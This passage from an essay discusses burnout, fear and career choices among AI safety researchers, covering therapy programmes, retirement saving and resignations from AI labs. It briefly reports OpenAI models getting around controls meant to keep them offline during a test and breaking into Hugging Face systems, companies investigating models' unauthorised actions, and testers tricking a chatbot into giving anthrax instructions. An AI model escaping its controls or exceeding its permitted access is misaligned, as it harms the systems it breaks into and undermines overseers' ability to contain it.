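Sprinting makes sense before a fixed deadline, such as a vote in parliament or the release of a new model, but it is a bad way to prepare for an unknown date. A believer in short timelines might object that there is no later period to save energy for, but sprinting can reduce the hours worked even within a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher works 45 hours a week all year, while another works 60 hours a week for 12 weeks, manages only 15 hours a week for the next 14, and repeats this. The sprinter has worked more total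 hours only during the first 18 weeks. The doctoral student, who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within a year, would put the chance of its arriving in those weeks at about 7%. By the end of the year, the steady worker has done 2,340 hours and the sprinter 1,860.

The example assumes that the sprinter crashes, but some people can work 60 hours a week for years, and Greenberg gives no data on how many. His advice draws on a book for which he and his co-author, Jeremy Stevenson, collected almost 500 techniques from more than 100 self-help books and over 20 kinds of therapy. They looked at the evidence for the broader strategies behind those techniques, but this doesn't show how well any of them works for AI safety researchers.

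Many people use social media to relax and end up reading alarming news about AI. Greenberg suggests replacing social media with something restful that they will be glad to have done, such as a walk or a call with a friend. Replacing it with more work fails because they still need rest.

Guilt can also keep people from resting. Greenberg accepts that guilt often makes people work, which is why they are afraid to give it up. He suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks where little depends on the result.

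### Fears that survive a look at the evidence

Cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, teaches people to notice distressing thoughts and change how they respond to them. In one common exercise, a patient who thinks a friend has stopped liking them lists the evidence for and against. The thought often turns out to be exaggerated, and the patient feels better.

Greenberg thinks weighing the evidence is the wrong exercise for someone who fears an AI catastrophe after years of reading about it. They have already done so and found the evidence alarming. Asking them to do it again may only show that the therapist hasn't understood the fear.

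The exercise may still help with the thoughts around the fear. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she felt guilty partly because she sensed she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Thinking about it realistically, she concluded that a few extra hours of work in a week would not decide whether the world was saved. A researcher can check whether their extra hours matter that much, or whether their colleagues think they are a fraud, without deciding how likely extinction is. They can also question a certainty that everyone is doomed, which Greenberg considers overconfident.

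He borrows a question about fear from the psychologist David Burns: if you had a dial that controlled how afraid you felt, where would you set it? Rodriguez had been inclined to think that constant fear was proportionate to the danger, but she said she would turn the dial far down, though not to zero. The question lets people consider how much fear is useful without changing their estimate of the risk.

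Checking the news may keep the fear going. People usually become less afraid of something by facing it, but Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified. He studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if they look doubtful, so he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe for people who check obsessively. Someone who reads every post about a new model may be learning a similar lesson. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the reader finds no new danger and is only reminded of an old one.

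AI safety researchers need some news, because a new forecast can change which project is worth doing. Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. The student who has decided to leave the thesis if the chance of having two more years falls below 36% could check the forecasts once a month, since checking every hour would almost never change the decision.

### Hopelessness about a project or about everything

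One essay written for people in AI safety claims that burnout in the field usually comes from lack of hope rather than overwork. Greenberg's figures give this only limited support. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression also reported burnout, they would make up only about half of the people who reported burnout. Some of the others may have lost faith in their project without calling themselves hopeless.

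The essay's practical advice is more useful than its claim about causes. It suggests that people who feel hopeless ask themselves whether they feel the same about things unrelated to AI safety. Someone who also expects a holiday, a friendship and a new hobby to go badly is probably describing a mood, while someone who looks forward to those but dreads opening their research notes may be judging the research. If a researcher gave their work the same low odds two years ago and felt fine, the odds alone don't explain why they feel terrible now.

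If a researcher feels hopeless about the project, the essay advises reassessing the chance that it will help, and stopping if that chance is too low. A month off won't improve a bad project. If the project is worth trying but will probably fail, the essay suggests choosing a version of the work that is enjoyable day to day, and spending more time with hopeful people. Nobody seems to have tested any of this advice in AI safety. Hopeful people might also make a researcher too optimistic about a project they should drop.

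If the hopelessness extends to everything, it is a bad time to make the decision. In the earlier example, finishing the thesis was worth 5 units in expectation and leaving was worth 3.6. Suppose depression makes the thesis seem only 70% as valuable. The student then estimates its expected value at 3.5 and leaves a project they should have finished. Someone in this position should get treatment first, or at least ask a colleague what the thesis is worth.

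Greenberg describes behavioural activation as one of the most effective treatments for depression. Depressed people tend to stop doing things they value, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. The treatment has a person list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy one of them, do it whatever the prediction, and then rate it. They usually enjoy it more than they expected. The method suits people whose gloomy beliefs may be partly true, because they can start without settling whether humanity will survive.

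The two questions can't always separate mood from judgement. A failing project can make someone miserable about the rest of their life, and someone who has just come to expect AI in 2028 may feel hopeless about holidays and hobbies because of AI. If the feeling lasts or spreads, a doctor or therapist is a better guide than a checklist.

### Peer-guided therapy groups

The most thoroughly measured remedy aimed at people in or near the field is Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab. In the version offered for 2026, groups of five or six people meet online for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the volunteers. Participants also complete a workbook, for a total of about five hours a week. They pay what they can afford.

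The charity's operations lead said the programme could raise productivity by four to eight hours a week. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* reports eight extra hours for a group of 48 participants. The announcement for 2026 also reports about eight extra hours, six of them "impactful". All these figures come from participants' own reports of their work before and after the programme.

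Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, evaluated three years of the programme with 218 participants. By week 12, self-rated productivity had risen by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the year, and mental health problems had fallen by about half a standard deviation. Scores on an eight-question depression test, which runs from 0 to 24, started between 8.6 and 9.9 and fell to between 6.2 and 7.3. Anxiety scores also fell each year, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025.

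The study had no comparison group for its 218 participants. People tend to join such a programme when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better three months later without it. After 40 hours in the programme and getting to know their group, they may also have wanted to report progress. Kuhlmeier and colleagues say that their results are preliminary and don't show that the programme caused the improvement.

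Part of the evaluation compared three versions of the programme and found no reliable differences in participants' mental health or productivity. One version had much less guidance, and its participants attended only 51% of sessions, compared with 81% for the standard version. The version with less guidance may work just as well, neither may do much, or the groups of about 40 to 60 people may have been too small to show a difference.

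At the start of 2024, Rethink Wellbeing said it aimed to run a randomised trial that year. The study it then registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let participants choose their own version of the program and had no untreated control group. A simple improvement would be to randomly assign some applicants to a waiting list and measure everyone at the same time. More than 350 people applied in 2023 and only 42 took part in the pilot study, so the charity could probably have done this without turning away anyone it had room for.

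In the pilot, Rethink Wellbeing reported a gain of about nine productive hours a week, roughly half of which came from working longer. Working longer is good news for someone who had been too depressed to work, but it could be a sign that the problem has got worse for one of the 68% who can't switch off.

### What controlled studies in medicine suggest

Doctors also work long hours with lives at stake, and researchers have tested remedies for their burnout against comparison groups. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti et al., 2017) combined 20 such tests, covering about 1,550 doctors. On average, the remedies reduced burnout by 0.29 standard deviations. Programmes that taught individual doctors to cope, for example through mindfulness or CBT, reduced it by 0.18. Changes to the organisation, such as shorter shifts or a lighter workload, reduced it by 0.45.

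The effect of the individual programmes is about a third the size of the improvement in mental health that CBT Lab participants reported. The studies measured different things in different people, so the ratio is not a reliable correction. But if only a third of the reported eight extra hours a week were due to the programme, participants would gain nearly three hours a week and make up the 40 hours it takes in about 15 weeks. That would still be worthwhile for most researchers, including the student, who gives AI only about a 6% chance of arriving in the 15 weeks after the course.

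Many people who could benefit from help don't ask for it. Satinsky and colleagues found that only about a quarter of doctoral students who reported mental health problems were getting treatment, and they list lack of time and fear of harming one's career among the common obstacles. Both probably apply in AI safety, a small field where a future employer may be a friend of a friend. One coach who had worked with effective altruists for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from them outside conferences. Several people have proposed a list of sympathetic therapists, but it would do little for people who don't seek help.

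The results from medicine are a reason to try changing working conditions as well as helping individuals cope. In AI safety, this might mean longer grants, clearer instructions from managers or a rule against weekend messages. Doctors' shifts are a poor model for research grants, so the field would need its own evidence. A funder could take applicants it ranks about equally and randomly assign half to receive a 12-month grant and half a six-month grant with the chance to reapply. After a year, it could compare the two groups' burnout and how much useful research each had finished. If the longer grants made no difference to burnout or research, job insecurity would look less important than it does now.

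## Accounts from researchers, former employees and therapists

In 2023 a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety described six problems that clients often brought. The account can help show what people in the field are anxious about, which a survey that only counts how many report anxiety can't. The therapist illustrated each problem with a named character and changed the details so that nobody could recognise a real client.

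### Six problems a therapist noticed

The first character, an engineer, works at a start-up that fights ageing. He believes AI will either kill everyone or bring a utopia in which nobody ages, so he decides his job is pointless and quits. Then he starts wondering whether he should invest, exercise or even floss. The therapist considers this a more acute form of an old problem, how to find meaning in a life that will end anyway. The engineer also misjudges some of these choices. His research may well be redundant if AI comes soon, but flossing takes only two minutes a day and will have been useful if AI comes late.

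An anxious woman who recently discovered AI safety can't tell whether she has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel more anxious and less understood. Greenberg also warned against treating this fear as irrational.

Two of the characters have little in their lives besides AI safety. One, a scientist who studies the inside of models, checks social media constantly and has a tattoo of a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips. He lives far from the cities where most of the field works, and when he explains alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives are only mildly curious. The other, an undergraduate, works harder than he ever has and neglects everything else until he burns out. At first he doesn't understand what has happened, and he becomes depressed because he can no longer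 work on AI safety.

A recent graduate finds the people in the field so impressive that he hardly dares to apply. When he does, every organisation rejects him, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills. His unhappiness seems to come more from the job market than from fear of extinction.

The last character, a computer scientist at a university, finds the arguments for extinction risk solid but knows that some leading researchers think people who worry about it are odd. She sometimes wonders whether the problem is really so serious. The therapist attributes her doubt to social pressure, but disagreement among experts is also evidence, and it can be reasonable to lower one's estimate of the risk because of it. Another person who worries about AI has written about a similar doubt, that the whole community might share a delusion. This person found the arguments more convincing when feeling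 calm.

A therapist meets only people who look for help, so these cases can't show which problem is most common. They can't establish causes either. The woman who fears AI, for instance, was already an anxious person.

### Pensions, children and rest

In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) recalls a conversation with an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022. The researcher said that none of his colleagues paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title overstates this remark, which doesn't rule out minimum contributions. The account is also second-hand, and Tobes admits to a so-so memory.

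In February 2023 Tobes felt a vague sense of doom most mornings, and thought it might come from the speed of AI progress, reading one forecast after another, the dark winter, a general tendency to worry, or not having secured funding for the next project. Tobes also knew a doctoral student who was frightened of AI and lonely, because everyone in his lab thought the danger was science fiction. A year later the student had left the doctorate and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him, so the belief alone doesn't explain his earlier misery.

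Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has stopped saving for retirement. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. The 401(k), an American workplace pension, was one he opened at Google. He couldn't have kept paying into it after he left the company in 2014, but he doesn't save for retirement in any other way either.

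The Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, translated a Business Insider article about a safety researcher who goes by the name Henry. Henry has given up dating to concentrate on his work and donates a third of his income to AI safety charities. In his spare time he is building a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years of food.

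*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* advises people with short timelines to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and to save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and would otherwise save $1,000 a month would save $200.

This is probably too little. Suppose someone divides a fixed sum between their working life and an equally long retirement, and each doubling of what they spend in either period makes them better off by the same amount. If p is the chance that they will need the retirement money, the best share to set aside is

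$$s = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The share they should save is a half if they are certain to need the money and a sixth if the chance is 20%. At 20%, they should therefore save a third of the normal amount rather than a fifth, because being poor in old age would hurt much more than a slightly tighter budget now.

Both calculations assume that savings are useless once AI arrives, which may be wrong. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the discussion site LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Two replied, both against stopping. One was being more careful with money than before, to get through whatever strange period AI might bring. This reader added that someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they would have their whole life ahead of them.

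After one person's timelines shortened dramatically in 2020, they and their wife put off having a second child indefinitely, although both very much wanted one. This person also spent two-thirds of their time working in San Francisco while their wife and child were in Boston. If their timelines had still been 30 years, as they were in 2019, they would probably have settled in Boston even if their work suffered somewhat.

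In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent considers separately whether having children is fair to the child and how it affects a person's work. The parent thinks that even five or ten happy years are better than none, and the family's older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. The parent admits to not having thought through futures worse than death. On work, the parent doubts the theories that having children makes people more productive, especially mothers, but thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. One compromise is to pay for a lot of childcare.

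Someone else who had thought about the question advised people who want children to have them soon, because young children take the most time and events in AI may demand more attention later. This makes sense for a researcher who expects the decisive period around 2032, but one who expects it in 2027 would be losing sleep to care for a young child during that period.

Belief in short timelines leads some people to postpone rest and family life and others to stop postponing them. The parent who wrote the essay takes the children travelling even when they miss school, and tries to put enjoying the present ahead of preparing for the future. Another person's timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months, a change they compared to receiving a terminal diagnosis. Counselling and antidepressants helped. They moved into AI work and now give more parties and spend more on everyday pleasures,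 but still save for retirement.

Both Soares and the parent mention C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb, in which he hoped that people would be playing tennis and bathing their children when the bomb came, rather than cowering. The parent thinks the passage neglects the duty to try to prevent the disaster. Soares has changed the ending to say he hopes people will be lobbying their governments for treaties when disaster comes.

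### Sick leave at Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four of the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, using a custom algorithm when it refused.

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had received professional counselling. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) summarised the report in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. The report relied on four people with knowledge of the matter, who named intense rounds of testing before new models were released as one cause. They also pointed to AI spreading faster than expected and rapidly becoming more capable.

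A tester would have trouble telling the effects of overwork from those of fear, since a new model brings both more tests to finish before a release date and a first look at abilities the public hasn't seen. The difference matters to managers because extra staff or more time with each model would help overworked testers but would do little for those frightened by what they find.

Four sources make it likely that the leave and counselling happened, but they don't show that the institute is unusual. "Several" people could be alarming or quite normal, depending on how many work there and how many were on leave a year earlier. No one has published a comparison with other government bodies under similar pressure.

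### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Coxon, the best-known person to leave an AI company this year, worked on capabilities rather than safety, making models more able and more autonomous. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, aged 27.

Coxon explained his reasons to New York Magazine, which in October published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The blogger 不懂经 (2026) describes the interviews at length in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Coxon said the job at first felt much like other mathematical research, but by the end he was afraid of the models the company was about to train, or at least the generation after. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the AI, but he expected an upcoming model to have equally good ideas of its own, so that a person could just tell it to do good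 research.

A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year settled the matter for Coxon. As he remembers it, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had always assumed society would take superintelligence seriously once it was close.

In his resignation post, Coxon accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that he said Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible company. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that an incident in July also helped persuade him to speak out. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off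 the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% but, unlike Coxon, has stayed at the company.

Coxon told the BBC that other staff were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He had just resigned in protest, so he isn't a neutral witness to his colleagues' feelings, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) partly supports his account. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. The reporters acknowledged that nobody outside could check warnings this vague.

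Fear among insiders is also weak evidence about the danger itself. Insiders have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also spend their days with people who share their expectations. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher Hall interviewed, regards the incidents so far as mostly security failures and thinks better security practice may be a more achievable first step.

### What other former employees objected to

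The people New York Magazine interviewed had left in different years and for different reasons. Five of them show the range.

| Former employee | Work | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Capabilities research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Losing control of the next models |
| Jeff Wu | Alignment research at OpenAI, then a job at Anthropic | Both companies' arguments for racing |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research at OpenAI | Leaders who agreed with concerns and did nothing |
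| Miles Brundage | Head of policy research at OpenAI | Companies checking their own safety |
| Pamela Mishkin | Head of economic research at OpenAI | A painful upheaval in people's jobs |

Wu worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them. He thought OpenAI emphasised AI's benefits and therefore had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but had to portray its rivals and China as irresponsible. In his view, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful AI.

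Most of the former employees already knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of those dangers. They later lost trust in the companies and their leaders, so a higher estimate of the risk explains only part of why they left. Mishkin's concern doesn't depend on extinction.

Other departures fit this pattern. David Robinson, who wrote about his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October, had led work on OpenAI's framework for preparing for dangerous models and had overseen the safety reports for 12 releases. He and his colleagues hurried from one release to the next without time to consider fundamental changes. CNN (2026) reported that a safety researcher named Sharma left Anthropic in February without giving a specific reason, but wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked Sharma and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

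The magazine interviewed only people who had left, and they will mostly give good reasons for leaving. Legal terms may also have kept some former employees out of the interviews. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, OpenAI made his vested shares conditional on a promise not to criticise the company. He refused and eventually kept the shares, but anyone who accepted such terms would be missing from the interviews.

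### Should a safety researcher stay?

The best reason to stay at an AI company is that employees can change what it does. In July 2026, employees of several leading companies signed a letter calling for tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatures, though another Fortune (2026) report the next day gave the figure as more than 1,100 and noted that Anthropic co-founders had signed. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Both were also reportedly working on more powerful models, so the letter may have delayed training without changing the companies' direction.

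Kokotajlo had a worse experience at OpenAI, where he found that leaders were very good at listening to people and agreeing with them, but then nothing happened. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said this could discourage others from raising concerns or working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). Hubinger has criticised the race in public and kept his job, so the risk of speaking out from inside a company evidently varies.

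Kokotajlo uses "moral debt" to describe an argument he often heard, that a company should first gain power and credibility and later use them to do good. Short timelines weaken this argument for newcomers because influence, like other career capital, is less valuable when AI may arrive before they gain it, while any harm from their work begins immediately. A senior researcher who already has the executives' attention does not have this problem, and may have more reason to stay as AI's arrival gets closer.

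The value of staying in a job also depends on who would take over. In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher removes five units of risk a year at a company, and their replacement would remove four. Staying is then worth only one unit a year, so an outside job worth two would be better. If the company would leave the post empty, staying is worth five.

The same subtraction applies to harm. If Coxon's successor speeds up the next model almost as much as he would have, his resignation has hardly slowed Anthropic. A researcher who assumes that someone else would do the damage should also assume that someone else would do the good, unless careful people are harder to find than capable ones. They may be, in which case a careful researcher on a safety team is harder to replace than Coxon was.

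Some people don't think these calculations settle the question. They may think it wrong to help build a system that could kill everyone, even if someone else would do it in their place, just as a getaway driver is still guilty when other drivers were available. Coxon's starting point was that he didn't want to take part. He planned to resign and then tell people, and he had no idea what would come next.

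Telling people turned out to matter most. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, but according to Fortune, even his departure did not have quite the effect of Coxon's post. A day or two before resigning, Coxon had contacted Soares, who suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said later. But Coxon's success is a poor guide to what later resignations will achieve, because the tenth of the year will get less attention than the first, and a former employee's knowledge of unreleased models is soon out of date.

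People who leave also lose things that outsiders can easily overlook. Besides salary and computing power, they lose their colleagues, and they learn what is happening later than those colleagues do. One researcher told Kokotajlo that he was now nobody, and asked who would protect him. Coxon thought people stayed partly to cope with powerlessness, because watching the next model in training feels a little like controlling it. He may be right about some people, but he was describing a choice he had rejected. Researchers who stay have given far fewer interviews about why.

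Some people have found other ways to influence the companies after leaving. Brundage founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies' safety measures, because he didn't want the companies judging their own work. Researchers who are undecided can stay and still resign next year, but they usually can't go back once they resign. That favours staying a little longer, but it can also become an excuse never to leave. As with a doubtful project, they can write down beforehand what would make them leave, such as the company dropping a particular safety test.

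### Stress, defeatism and desperate acts

A 2026 forum post calls for more psychological help for people in AI safety and describes three moods in the community. Some people are under intense stress, some have given up hope, and others carry on as usual. The writer sees all three as forms of one psychological problem, a failure to match effort to the situation. A stressed researcher might work at an unsustainable pace, while one who has given up might stop looking for plans that could work. Someone carrying on as usual might say that AI will arrive in 2028 but still follow a plan made for 2045.

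The writer thinks the field already loses a lot of productive work to strain, and that losing senior people is particularly serious because newcomers can't quickly replace their years of experience. The writer says the evidence is anecdotal, mostly from seeing colleagues get more done once someone had dealt with these problems.

The writer's main fear is what frightened people might do. After the Hugging Face incident, some people in the field began to say "we are in the endgame", and the writer expects many more to say so after a worse incident. The writer believes that desperate measures are necessary and often lead to better results, but the damage from a few of them could outweigh everything else the field achieves. The post offers no firm rule for telling the helpful measures from the harmful ones. The argument against drastic acts when the odds of survival are low is a start, since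 a reckless plan can destroy even a small chance.

One reader with longer and more uncertain timelines replied that the right frame of mind depends on when AI arrives. Preparing people for an endgame might help if it arrives next year but do harm if it takes twenty years. This makes it hard to design support for the whole field, because a programme that encourages urgency would suit some participants and wear out others.

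Another reader worried about who would provide the help. When people get emotional support, research colleagues and career advice from the same small group, the group can start to resemble a cult. It is also the wrong place to test a desperate idea, since everyone there has read the same forecasts. Outside therapists avoid this problem, though confidentiality agreements may stop some researchers from discussing the work that causes their stress. The reader asked whether any company forbids such conversations. Even if one does, a therapist can notice that a patient has stopped sleeping without knowing what an unreleased model can do. A friend who expects AI to take decades can also help, because that friend has no reason to think that ordinary limits on behaviour no longer apply.
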